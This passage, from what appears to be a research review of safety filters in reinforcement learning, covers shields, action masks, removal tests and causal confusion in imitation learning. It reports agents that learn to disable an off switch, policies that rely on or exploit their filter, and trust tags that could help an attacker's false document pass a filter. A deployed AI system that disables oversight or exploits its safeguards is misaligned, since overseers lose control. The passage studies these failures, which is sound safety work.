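| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

None of the algorithms avoided the whisky without also disabling the off switch. An algorithm that takes interference into account avoids the whisky, but it disables the switch for the same reason. Virtual Sarsa's result on the off switch is the least certain because individual runs fluctuated between strategies, probably due to a fixed learning rate.

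A developer can avoid the trade-off by changing which action the training data records. If the data for the whisky task recorded the move the policy chose, instead of the random move that was executed, Q-learning would treat drunkenness as part of the environment and learn to avoid the whisky. This works only when the interference depends on the policy's choice in the current state, so it would not work for a supervisor who simulates the policy in other situations.

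These results leave out policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that did well and are usually used to train robots and language models. Langlois and Everitt tested the simplest one, REINFORCE, on three levers worth 1, 0 and −1, with interference that favoured levers the policy was unlikely to pull. The evolution strategy learned to choose the worst lever most often, so the interference tended to select a better one, and it averaged 0.55. Q-learning always chose the best lever and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the best and middle levers and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work, so their results can't simply be applied to a language model trained behind a guard.

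### Ignoring the filter does not teach the hazard

An algorithm that ignores its filter is not guaranteed to avoid relying on it. If Q-learning finds the best policy for the unfiltered world, that policy should avoid hazards without the filter's help. But the proof that Q-learning finds this policy requires the agent to keep executing every action in every state, and a filter that always blocks an action prevents this. Langlois and Everitt note that the usual remedy, occasional random choices, does not guarantee enough exploration when something can change the actions.

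Suppose a Q-learning robot starts with every value at zero and loses one point for each move. A filter blocks a move that would crash the robot and lose it 100 points. As the robot tries the permitted moves, their values become negative. The blocked move never runs, so its value stays at zero and it looks like the best choice. The maximum in the update also passes this zero back to earlier states, which can draw the robot towards the hazard. The filter prevents the crash while it is on, but if it is removed, the robot crashes at the first opportunity.

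Starting every value at −1,000 would avoid the crash without teaching the robot anything about the hazard. A neural network would estimate the missing value from similar situations, but the estimate might be wrong. To learn the true value, the policy needs information about the hazard, such as crashes in a simulator, examples labelled as dangerous, or a reward that reflects the harm the filter prevented. The algorithm determines whether the policy learns to avoid the filter, but learning to avoid the hazard also depends on what the filter allowed the policy to experience.

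### When a perfect filter costs nothing

Recording the proposed action instead of the executed one makes the filter part of the environment, like a wall that a robot cannot walk through. Oh and colleagues use this approach in their proof that training behind a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the long run.

Let Ω\* be the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the system safe for ever, and let a safe action be one that is certain to keep the system inside Ω\*. A perfect filter φ takes the state and the proposed action, and meets two conditions for every state in Ω\*:

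- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever action a the policy proposes.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The *filtered Markov decision process* has transition probabilities P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and rewards r(s, φ(s, a)). The policy proposes action a, the system executes the filter's output φ(s, a), and the learning algorithm credits the result to a.

Oh and colleagues' theorem has three parts. First, the system never fails during training. Second, any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges on the filtered one, provided its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold. Third, a policy within ε of the best return in the filtered world is also within ε of the best never-failing policy when it runs through the filter.

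The proof of the last part shows that the best value in the filtered world, a maximum over everything the policy might propose, equals the best value for never-failing policies, a maximum over safe actions. The two are equal because a perfect filter lets through every safe action and nothing else, so both maxima cover the same set of executed actions.

The theorem depends on the following conditions.

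| Condition | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| The set Ω\* is not empty | No starting point allows guaranteed safety |
| Every training episode starts inside Ω\* | No policy can rule out failure from that start, and the filter may have no safe action to offer |
| The environment's rules and rewards stay the same | The best policy can change during training, and the convergence proof no longer applies |
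| Rewards are bounded | The total reward may be infinite, so policies cannot be compared |
| The states, actions and functions meet technical conditions (Ω\* is closed and the functions are measurable) | The expected values in the proof may not exist |
| The filter stops every unsafe action | The system can fail, both in training and in use |
| The filter permits every safe action | The best safe policy may be out of reach |
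| The filter stays the same during training | The policy adapts to a filter that no longer exists |
| The same filter runs in use | The guarantee covers neither the policy alone nor the policy with another filter |
| Training finds a nearly optimal policy | Performance may be poor, since the theorem gives no limit on how long training takes |

A perfect filter is the hardest condition to meet. The exact method for computing one becomes impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions. The robot car in Oh and colleagues' experiments had at least 40 sensor readings, so they tested approximations on two driving tasks. One filter simulated up to 100 steps ahead and allowed an action only if the car could still come to a stop. Cars trained with this filter had no safety violations in five runs of each task, and their final returns matched or exceeded those of cars trained without a filter. A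 second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods had. These results suggest that the theorem is a useful guide even when the filter only approximates a perfect one. *FAITH*, the paper on training humanoid robots, applies the same theorem but states that the theorem gives no guarantee for a learned filter.

The theorem is also compatible with a policy that has learned nothing about the hazard. Suppose a robot is facing a wall and the filter replaces "forward" with "stop". During training with the filter, proposing "forward" has the same result and reward as proposing "stop", so the two proposals have the same value and an optimal policy may choose either. If the developer removes the filter, a policy that chose "stop" is still safe, while one that chose "forward" hits the wall. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues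 (2025) call this effect *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

When Q-learning records the executed actions, it has no data about the blocked move. The filtered process has plenty of data for that move, but all of it describes the replacement, so neither record contains the crash that the filter prevented.

### Policies that cooperate with a filter

A policy learns to avoid an override when the filter's replacement is worse for the task than the best safe action. For example, if the filter brakes hard whenever a robot runs at an opponent, and a sidestep would be safe and faster, the robot gets more reward by proposing the sidestep.

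*Turning Safety into Competence* relies on this effect. Two four-legged robots try to reach each other's end of a small field, and a robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The developers first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policies through that filter, with no penalty for overrides, and kept the filter on in deployment. Oh and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly because each robot's environment includes an opponent that is also learning. The paper proves a version for two players with perfect filters. If neither player can do better by changing strategy in the filtered game, the same holds in the original game as long as both players use only safe strategies.

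To test whether training with the filter mattered, the developers also trained robots with four other safety methods and added the filter only after training. The table shows how often each kind of robot won in two games: one where both robots had the same task, and another where one robot attacked and the other defended.

| Training method | Same task, no filter | Same task, filter added | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter added |
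|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Limit on expected violations | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Self-adjusting penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

Robots trained and run with the filter won 76.5% of same-task games and 77.5% of attack-and-defence games. Adding the filter only after training made the four other kinds of robot safer in same-task games but did not raise their win rates much. In attack-and-defence games, it lowered the win rates of three of the four by 10 to 22 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some situations, so the filter repeatedly interrupted them. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the comparison measures wins and safety violations, not how often the filter intervened.

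*FAITH* makes a cleaner comparison because it changes only whether the policy trains through the filter. On a task where a simulated car drives in a circle, the average return was 19.2 with this training and 9.0 when the filter was applied only in use. The share of safe episodes fell slightly, from 100% to 98.4%. A policy trained from scratch through the finished filter did about as well as the original, with a return of 18.5 and no violations. The policy apparently needs to train through the filter, but the filter can be finished first.

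*FAITH* also tests a new filter with the same policy. The developers replaced the network that corrected actions with a search through 1,025 random candidates and kept the same estimate of which actions were safe. The car's return barely changed, but its safety fell from 100% to 96.9%. The policy may have adapted to the old filter's particular corrections. The search might also have been a worse filter, since it may miss good actions that a trained network would find. Training a new policy with the search would distinguish between these explanations.

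All of this supports using the same filter throughout, as *Turning Safety into Competence* insists. A policy that cooperates with its filter also comes to rely on it. If the policy has learned to plan around when the filter will brake, a replacement that brakes later may leave it in trouble. The guarantee for two players has the same limit, because it assumes perfect filters. Even with the filter on, the robots in the same-task game broke a safety rule in 10% of games, and the paper leaves the effect of imperfect filters as an open question. A policy could also benefit from exploiting a learned filter's mistakes, which is a separate danger from losing the filter.

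### Why an override teaches so little

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, explain the loss of information in terms of the training update. Most algorithms for continuous control train two networks together. The *critic* estimates how good an action is, and the policy moves towards actions that the critic rates more highly. With a filter η between the policy and the environment, the direction of the policy's update is

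∇J(θ) = E[∇_θ η(s, π_θ(s)) · ∇_a C(s, a)],

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, C is the critic and a is the action that ran. The first factor measures how the executed action responds to a small change in the policy. During a hard override, the filter runs its own fallback action whatever the policy proposed, so a small change in the policy has no effect. The first factor is then zero, and the critic's opinion never reaches the policy.

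The developer can instead have the critic evaluate the proposed action, with the filter treated as part of the environment. The update then reaches the policy, but it often contains no useful direction. Markgraf and colleagues prove this for filters that move an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. All the unsafe actions that the filter moves to the same point have the same value, so a perfectly accurate critic is flat across them. In their example, they updated a simulated quadrotor's policy 50 times in a single situation. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was also safe. With the filter in the environment, it settled on an unsafe action, which the filter corrected to a safe action that was not the best one. An inaccurate critic can sometimes do better, because its errors may create a slope across actions that have the same value.

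A flat critic also hides how serious a hazard is. If one move would scratch a robot and another would destroy it, but the filter replaces both with "stop", the policy receives the same reward for each.

Cao and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The safety fallback always pulled the cart back to the centre, while the task was to hold it at the centre, 10 cm away or 20 cm away. For the two off-centre targets, the rate of overrides fell at first but stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, before it reached zero. The critic's errors rose sharply at the same time. This doesn't contradict Oh and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that training succeeds and that the filter permits every safe action. A fallback that pulls the cart away from its target may well violate the second condition.

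Their alternative blends the two actions instead of switching between them:

executed action = (1 − λ) × policy's action + λ × fallback action

The weight λ rises smoothly from 0 in clearly safe states to 1 at the safety boundary. A small change in the policy's action changes the executed action by 1 − λ times as much, so the policy receives some signal before the filter takes over. At the boundary, λ is 1 and the signal disappears. On a simulated quadrotor, blending reached an average return of 740.8 with no violations, compared with an average return of 17.5 and 50 violations for hard switching. Hard switching did slightly better on a task of regulating blood glucose, so the harm it causes depends on the task.

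In the cart experiment, λ fell during training, which Cao and colleagues describe as less reliance on the safe fallback. But training also adjusts how sharply λ rises near the boundary. The average λ can therefore fall because the policy has learned to stay in safer states, or because the same state now triggers less intervention. Only the first would make the policy safer without the fallback.

The more common remedy is a penalty for each correction, such as the one Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used with their drone. The penalty grows with the size of the correction, which gives the critic a gradient, so the policy can learn to propose actions closer to the safe ones. Markgraf and colleagues point out that the penalty also changes the policy's objective. The policy learns to avoid whatever the filter corrects, including harmless actions that the filter blocks by mistake, and it receives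 no penalty for a dangerous action that the filter misses.

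## Experiments that put a telltale signal among the inputs

A policy that learns by imitation is trained on recordings of what an expert saw and did, without a reward that could penalize corrections. It can learn to use anything in the recordings that gives away the expert's action as a shortcut. Researchers have added such signals on purpose to test whether policies use them.

### The brake light

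The best-known case is an illustration in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both networks match the driver's actions in the recordings, but only the one with the covered dashboard drives well on the road. The network that sees the light has learned to brake when it is on, although the light is only an effect of braking.

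A policy can copy the driver almost perfectly and still be unable to drive. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, in which the driver brakes ten times for 20 frames each, and the light in each frame shows whether the brake was on in the frame before. The rule "brake when the light is on" is then wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it makes 20 errors and is 98% accurate. On the road, the policy starts with the brake off, so the light is off and the policy doesn't brake. The light therefore stays off, and the policy misses all ten stops.

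A test on new recordings would not reveal the problem, because the light follows the driver's decisions there too. The light is just as accurate on the road, where it still shows whether the brake was on a moment ago. But on the road it shows the policy's own last action, whereas in the recordings it showed the decision of a driver who had seen the pedestrian. In the hospital studies, a signal could lose its meaning when doctors changed their habits, but here the signal loses its meaning once the policy is in control.

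De Haan and colleagues call this *causal misidentification*, though it is now usually called *causal confusion*, after the paper's title. A policy has this problem when it relies on something that accompanies the expert's action in the recordings but does not cause it.

### More information, worse results

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were policies already trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning. In one version of each task, the imitator could see the previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, this was an extra number in the list of measurements, and the learner was not told which number it was. In the games, it was a small white digit in the corner of the screen. In the other version, MountainCar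 and Hopper had random noise in place of the extra number, and the games had no digit. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

Imitators that did not see the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the digit predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better but played the game worse.

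*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with recordings of people playing 15 Atari games. Scores fell in all 15 games when the previous action was visible, by a median of about a quarter. The table shows six of the games, including the two with the largest falls and the two with the smallest.

| Game | Score without the previous action | Score with the previous action | Fall |
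|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 733.9 | 263.2 | 64% |
| Qbert | 8,645.8 | 3,597.1 | 58% |
| Frostbite | 1,652.0 | 990.7 | 40% |
| UpNDown | 5,661.5 | 4,270.2 | 25% |
| Enduro | 318.7 | 291.0 | 9% |
| Freeway | 22.4 | 22.1 | 1% |

This is strong evidence that adding a telltale signal can harm a policy, but the range of results shows that the damage depends heavily on the task. Most of these policies also kept a good part of their skill, unlike the car that never brakes.

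Inputs can also contain giveaways that no experimenter added. De Haan and colleagues point to a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. A policy that could see its car's recent positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that could not, but drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021), the giveaway was Pong's scoreboard. A policy trained with the scoreboard visible did badly when the experimenters covered it. The scoreboard was not necessary for playing well, since a policy trained with it covered played well either way.

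### Finding the causes by trial

Analysing the recordings may not be enough to identify the giveaway. De Haan and colleagues tried this in MountainCar by measuring the mutual information between each input and the expert's action. It was 0.377 and 0.707 bits for the two measurements that the expert used and 0.654 bits for the previous action, so the giveaway was more informative than one of the true causes. A standard method for finding causes measures how much information each input adds once the previous state and action are known. None of the three added more than 0.03 bits, because the car's position and speed follow almost entirely from its previous state and the previous action. A developer using this method would wrongly conclude that nothing the expert saw caused its actions.

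Their remedy is to experiment, in three steps:

1. Treat each of the n inputs as either a cause of the expert's action or not. This gives 2ⁿ possible causal graphs, and each graph G is a list of n ones and zeros.
2. Train a single network to imitate the expert under all of these graphs. For each training example, draw a random G, blank out the inputs marked zero, and give the network the remaining inputs along with the list. In symbols, the policy is π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]), where X is the observation and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.
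3. Run the policy with different graphs and keep the one that works best. After each episode, a linear model updates a weight for each input according to the total rewards so far. The next graph is drawn with probability proportional to exp(w · G), where w is the list of weights, so inputs that have helped appear more often.

An expert's answers can replace the rewards in the third step. The developer collects the situations in which policies with different graphs disagree most, asks the expert what to do in them, and favours the graphs whose policies agree with the answers. In the driving example, it would be useful to ask about a pedestrian in the road while the brake light is off. A policy that uses the light would drive on, and one that uses the road would brake, so the expert's answer distinguishes them.

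For the Atari games, another network first compressed the screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Thirty inputs allow over a billion graphs, but the linear model needs only one weight per input.

In MountainCar and Hopper, running the policy for a few tens of episodes identified the true causes and raised its reward close to that of a policy that had never seen the previous action. In Pong and UpNDown, the remedy recovered all of the score lost to the digit, though compressing the screen had already lowered scores somewhat. The remedy also improved scores in Enduro. Expert answers helped in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games, probably because agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of playing well.

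The remedy is harder to apply when the inputs don't correspond to separate things in the world. De Haan and colleagues showed this by mathematically mixing MountainCar's three inputs, so that each one contained some of the previous action. The reward fell from −137 to −145 when they chose the graph by running the policy, and from −140 to −165 when they chose it by asking the expert. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* later tested the remedy on 27 Atari games. Without trial runs, it averaged 71.7% of human performance, compared with 73.2% for plain imitation, and trial runs improved it only slightly.

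Random blanking alone was a weaker remedy. De Haan and colleagues hid random inputs while training policies, then supplied every input when the policies were used. This helped in MountainCar and Hopper but in only one of the three Atari games. The result fits the earlier calculation, in which a policy trained with its flag hidden half the time still followed the flag whenever it was visible.

The full remedy permanently masks the telltale signal, which is suitable for a brake light but not for a scanner's warnings. The third step also needs something other than the filter to judge the policy, and trial runs in which the policy may fail, so dangerous tasks would need a simulator.

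A policy that practises the task during training may avoid causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues also tested GAIL, a method in which the policy acts for itself and learns to make its behaviour hard to distinguish from the expert's. In Hopper, GAIL did about equally well with and without the previous action, although it needed about 1,500 episodes. This is probably because the policy had already seen the signal that its own actions produced. The brake-light problem is therefore mainly evidence about agents that imitate recordings, such as the logs of an older agent that worked behind a filter, and weaker evidence about agents that learn by reinforcement with the filter running.

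### Later remedies

The same 2021 paper proposed a remedy that needs no trial runs. A network groups the parts of each image that look alike, such as paddles or digits, and training hides whole groups at random so that the policy can't depend on any one object. This raised the average on the 27 games from 73.2% to 105.6% of human performance. But the policy still sees every object once it is deployed, and the method doesn't identify which objects are causes.

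Banayeeanzade and colleagues used the expert's eyes instead. They recorded where people looked while playing, and added a penalty that pushed the network's activity towards those places:

total loss = imitation loss + λ × gaze loss

The gaze loss measures the mismatch between the network's activity and the player's gaze, and λ sets its weight. With the previous action on screen, scores improved in 14 of the 15 games, by 27% on average, but in only four games did they reach those of plain imitation without the giveaway. In UpNDown, the gaze penalty made almost no difference. The method assumes that people don't look at the giveaway. A person reviewing files for a coding agent ought to read the scanner's warnings, so gaze data would direct the agent's attention to them too.

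Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, applied the search over causal graphs to a simulated robot that passes a red cube from one arm to the other. During training, six other cubes lay on the table. A plain imitator succeeded in 89% of trials with those cubes present and 23% without them. The search raised these figures to 96% and 82%. This probably wasn't causal confusion of the brake-light kind, because the six cubes never moved or changed colour and so couldn't reveal the expert's next action. The imitator may have failed simply because the table looked unfamiliar without them. Varying the number, position and colour of the extra cubes during training did slightly better than the search, at 91%, but required new demonstrations.

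Recent robot models still learn to use traces of the expert's previous action as cues, as with the brake light. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests models that control robots from images and written instructions. In the demonstrations for one task, packing a fast-food order, the table always had two burgers at the start, and the operator always packed one first. The models learned to treat a single burger on the table as the cue to pack the fries, instead of keeping track of what they had packed.

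### Tags that mark which text to believe

In the driving and game experiments, the signal mattered because the policy could see it while acting. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a marker on training text can affect a language model's later answers to questions that don't contain the marker.

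Researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about famous people whose names had been replaced with random aliases. The training data included questions with answers, such as one saying that xyz was a queen, and separate definitions, such as one saying that xyz is Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, each a meaningless six-character string. Definitions with the reliable tag always fit the answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did, so one might identify abc as Socrates when every answer about abc described someone else. The data contained no explanation of the tags.

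In a second stage, the model trained only on correct definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and no questions. The experimenters then asked it about the new aliases without showing any tags. It answered correctly more often for aliases whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. Its training error on the two sets of definitions was almost identical, and nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating them differently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*, because the first stage had changed how the model learned in the second.

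They describe the differences as "small but significant", based on 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, though the model answered fewer of those questions correctly. The effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It disappeared when the name came before the alias in the definitions. It also appeared in an image network and, weakly, in a small language model trained from scratch, so it doesn't depend on earlier training on text about trustworthy sources.

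Other runs made the tags less reliable in the first stage. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and learned more from definitions that fit the answers. When the tags were right for 95% of people, it learned more from wrong definitions with the reliable tag than from right definitions with the unreliable one, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted the wrong definitions. The scanner's flag in the earlier calculation was also right 95% of the time and also outweighed the direct evidence. If a model learned to trust a filter's "safe" label in this way, the label would lead it to learn more from a false document that an attacker got past the filter.

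On the direct question about names, the model did better with definitions that carried a new tag than with those that carried the reliable tag. This doesn't fit the idea that the model had simply learned to favor definitions with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain the result, and it did not occur when they combined the two stages. The gap between the original tags may arise partly because the model learned to discount definitions with the unreliable tag.

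The cause of the effect is also uncertain. It may lie in the gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the model. After the first stage, the gradient from a new definition was more similar to the gradient from its matching questions when the definition had the reliable tag, so learning the definition would also improve the answers. The model probably doesn't look up the tag when it answers, because a simple classifier could not recover the tag from the model's internal activity. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the result as an inference about how reliable each source is. Whatever the cause, removing the tags after training would not undo their effect, since the test questions already had none.

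Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that they used only toy datasets and that the effect still needs testing on the kind of data used to train real language models. The learners used both the tags in that study and the digit on the Atari screen without being told to, but neither marker came from a working safety filter. The digit repeated a past action, and the experimenters assigned the tags knowing the answers. When they made some tags wrong, they chose at random which people got the wrong ones. A real filter has to infer its verdicts from evidence and tends to make mistakes on hard cases, where a policy is also likely to need help.

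In another version of the experiment, the definition and its tag came directly before each question, as a guard's warning can in an agent's context. The model learned to use definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable one, even for aliases it had not seen in training.

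## Experiments that remove the filter after training

A removal test uses a working filter instead of digits or tags. The experimenter runs a trained policy on the same task with its filter on and then off, without further training. The drop in score measures how much the policy relies on the filter. Unlike a perturbation test, a removal test also works on a policy that has never observed its filter.

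An experiment that removes the filter after training needs a control, because even a policy trained without a filter will make some mistakes that a filter would have prevented. Running the same test on such a policy shows how much of the drop in performance comes from training with the filter.

### Snake with and without a shield

Könighofer and colleagues ran a removal test with such a control on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors. A player wins by being the first to eat all the apples of its own colour, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie.

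At each crossing, the shield estimates the probability of a collision within the next 15 steps for each corridor the snake could take, assuming the snake plays as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks every corridor whose risk is above a threshold λ. If every corridor's risk is above λ, the shield leaves only the safest one open. The experimenters used a strict shield (λ = 0.01) and a permissive one (λ = 0.5).

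A deep Q-learning agent trained for 270,000 steps under each of four regimes. One had no shield, and another had a strict shield that blocked actions without penalizing the agent. The other two had a shield, strict in one and permissive in the other, that also penalized the agent 100 points for every action it blocked, whether or not the agent would have chosen that action.

The table shows results for the third of the study's three agents. This agent received 10 points for an apple, 100 for a win, −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie, which encouraged it to win by cutting off its opponent, and that meant getting dangerously close. Each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

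| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Wins lost on removal | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 | 78.1 | 96.0 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 | 208 | 39.1 | 93.3 |
| Strict shield with penalty | 776 | 919 | 143 | 60.3 | 97.5 |
| Permissive shield with penalty | 741 | 925 | 184 | 45.1 | 96.9 |

With the shield on, the snake never lost through a collision and could lose only if its opponent finished its apples first. The policies differ mainly in how often they would choose a fatal corridor, and the shield blocks those choices before they can affect the score. The four results with the shield are within 19 wins of each other, which is about what chance alone would produce. Without the shield, the gap between the best and worst policies is 172 wins.

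All three shielded regimes earned more reward during training than the unshielded one, so a developer who compared training curves would have ranked the policy that performs best without a shield last. With the study's first, simpler agent, the shielded version won 96 of 100 games and the unshielded version won 54. The shield was still active in those games, so the comparison doesn't separate the policy's skill from the shield's help.

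The difference between 870 and 698 wins can't be explained by chance in the games, though chance in training might explain part of it, since the study reports one result per regime and no repeated training runs. But the second agent, which had a different map and rewards that favoured collecting apples, showed the same pattern. Every 10,000 steps, the experimenters paused training and played 1,000 games without a shield. In these games, the version trained without a shield had fewer collisions and higher rewards than the version trained with one.

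### Penalties for blocked actions

Penalising blocked actions should teach the agent about dangers it would otherwise miss. In Snake, the penalty recovered 78 of the 172 lost wins with the strict shield and 43 with the permissive one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty arrives too early. An unshielded agent loses points for the move that causes the crash, while a shielded agent is penalised for a move that might lead to a crash several steps later, and the danger is harder to recognise that far ahead.

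Another possible reason is that a shielded agent rarely sees the positions that blocked moves would have led to. Once it makes a mistake without the shield, it is in an unfamiliar position and may well make another. The permissive shield let through moves with up to a 50% risk, so the agent trained with it probably had some real collisions to learn from, but it still did no better than the agent trained with the strict shield. The experiments used only one size of penalty.

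Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure eight, using a penalty for the filter's corrections. The weight of this penalty, α, mattered a great deal. They trained five policies at each value of α and tested each policy from 100 starting points. A perfect flight would score 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter and no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
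| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A weight of α = 1 gave the best return under the filter, but the resulting policy could barely fly the course without it. A weight of 10 lowered the filtered return by less than 2%, and the average return did not fall when the filter was removed. The standard deviation without the filter was 50, so some flights must have gone badly.

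Without the filter, every group of policies broke the flight limits, even those that earned good returns, although groups with heavier penalties did so less often. The figure eight extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so a drone could earn more by ignoring the limits. This probably helps explain why the policies trained without a filter scored higher without one. A removal test therefore has to measure violations as well as reward.

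Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also found that penalties help. They compared several ways of training behind a filter on a simpler simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. Adding a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, both when the filter replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones and when it moved them to the nearest safe one. The intervention rate can be measured with the filter on, but it is a poor substitute for a removal test, because a drone that needs its filter only once per flight has a very low rate and may still crash on every flight without it.

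### Withdrawing the shield during training

In Snake, training behind a shield produced a worse policy than training without one. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, found the opposite on six grid-based tasks in which the agent has incomplete information. In one task, a rover must cross a grid without running out of fuel, but its position and fuel readings are unreliable. In another, the agent must cross a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. The shield tracks every place the agent could be and permits only moves that avoid both traps and dead ends.

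The experimenters trained agents with the policy-gradient method REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes. Some agents had a shield for the first 1,000 episodes and then lost it, either suddenly or gradually. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield operated fell from 1 to 0. As it fell, the agent could occasionally take a forbidden action and receive the negative reward for it, while the shield still blocked most of the others.

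The table gives the number of episodes with a safety violation, out of 5,000, averaged over the six tasks.

| Shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

After training, agents that had lost their shield all at once broke the safety rule in 10% of episodes, half the rate of agents that had never had one. Gradual withdrawal reduced the rate to 0.1%, and these agents earned about as much reward as agents that still had a shield. The low number of violations during training was partly due to the shield, which was still blocking some actions for part of that time.

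The figures for sudden withdrawal also show reliance on the shield. The shield prevented every violation in the first 1,000 episodes, so all 1,867 violations must have come in the 4,000 episodes after its removal. That is 47% of those episodes, not far below the 63% for agents that trained without a shield. Carr and colleagues expected this, and write that an agent whose shield suddenly disappears "must learn to avoid some unsafe actions".

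### Why the two studies disagree

The results disagree partly because the tests were designed differently. The Snake policies were frozen before their shield was removed, while the grid agents kept learning for thousands of episodes without theirs. Testing a frozen policy better represents a product whose filter fails in use. The grid results are more relevant to a developer who plans to remove the filter and can train the policy further, presumably in a simulator.

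The unshielded controls also differed between Snake and the grids. An unshielded Snake agent collects apples from the start and learns to play well, so the shield provides little besides protection. On the grids, rewards are so rare that unshielded agents often learned very little. In the maze of traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield but reached the goal after about 47 with it. In a task that required getting past patrolling robots, unshielded agents learned to stay in a corner and earned an average reward of −100, when 991 was possible.

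Training with the grid shield therefore taught the agents where the rewards were, and they could still use that knowledge without the shield. The shield blocked dead ends as well as traps, which led the agents to goals they would rarely have found on their own. But they broke the rule so often after the shield was removed that they must have learned little about the traps.

The grid agents also kept one part of the safety system, the list of places they might be. This list was part of their input and came from the same model of the environment as the shield. Carr and colleagues note that the trained agents can't run without it. A complete removal test would have taken away both the shield and the list.

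In a further test on the maze of traps, Carr and colleagues gave an unshielded agent the list of moves that the shield would have permitted, but let it choose any move. It did far worse than a shielded agent that received only the ordinary observations. This is one of the few cases where a policy could observe the output of a real safety filter during training, and the agent apparently failed to make good use of it. Unlike a policy that learns by imitation, one that learns from rare rewards must first discover that the output is worth following. The test covers only one task and one way of presenting the list, so it is weak evidence about other agents.

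### Removing action masks

Games and planning software often use an action mask to exclude moves that the rules make impossible. The excluded moves are mostly useless instead of dangerous, but the mask affects learning in the same way as a shield that blocks actions. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show this with a small example. A policy gives each of four actions, A to D, a score of 1, so it chooses each with probability 0.25. It chooses A and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, training changes the four scores in proportion to

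(0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25),

which raises the score of A and lowers the rest. If a mask excludes C, the change is

(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33).

The score of C does not change. Suppose the developer applies this update once in full and then removes the mask. The policy now chooses C 23% of the time and B and D 16% each. Training has made the forbidden action the second most likely choice by lowering the scores of B and D. In a neural network, the score of C would also shift because the actions share internal weights, but nothing in the training ensures that it goes down.

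Huang and Ontañón then trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game. The mask limited which unit the agent could command and which it could attack. They did four training runs on each map size and tested the same agents without the mask. For comparison, they trained other agents with a penalty for invalid orders instead of a mask. The table shows the best result from the four penalty sizes they tried, including zero.

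| Map | Return with mask | Return with mask removed | Orders to no valid unit, mask removed | Best return from training without a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
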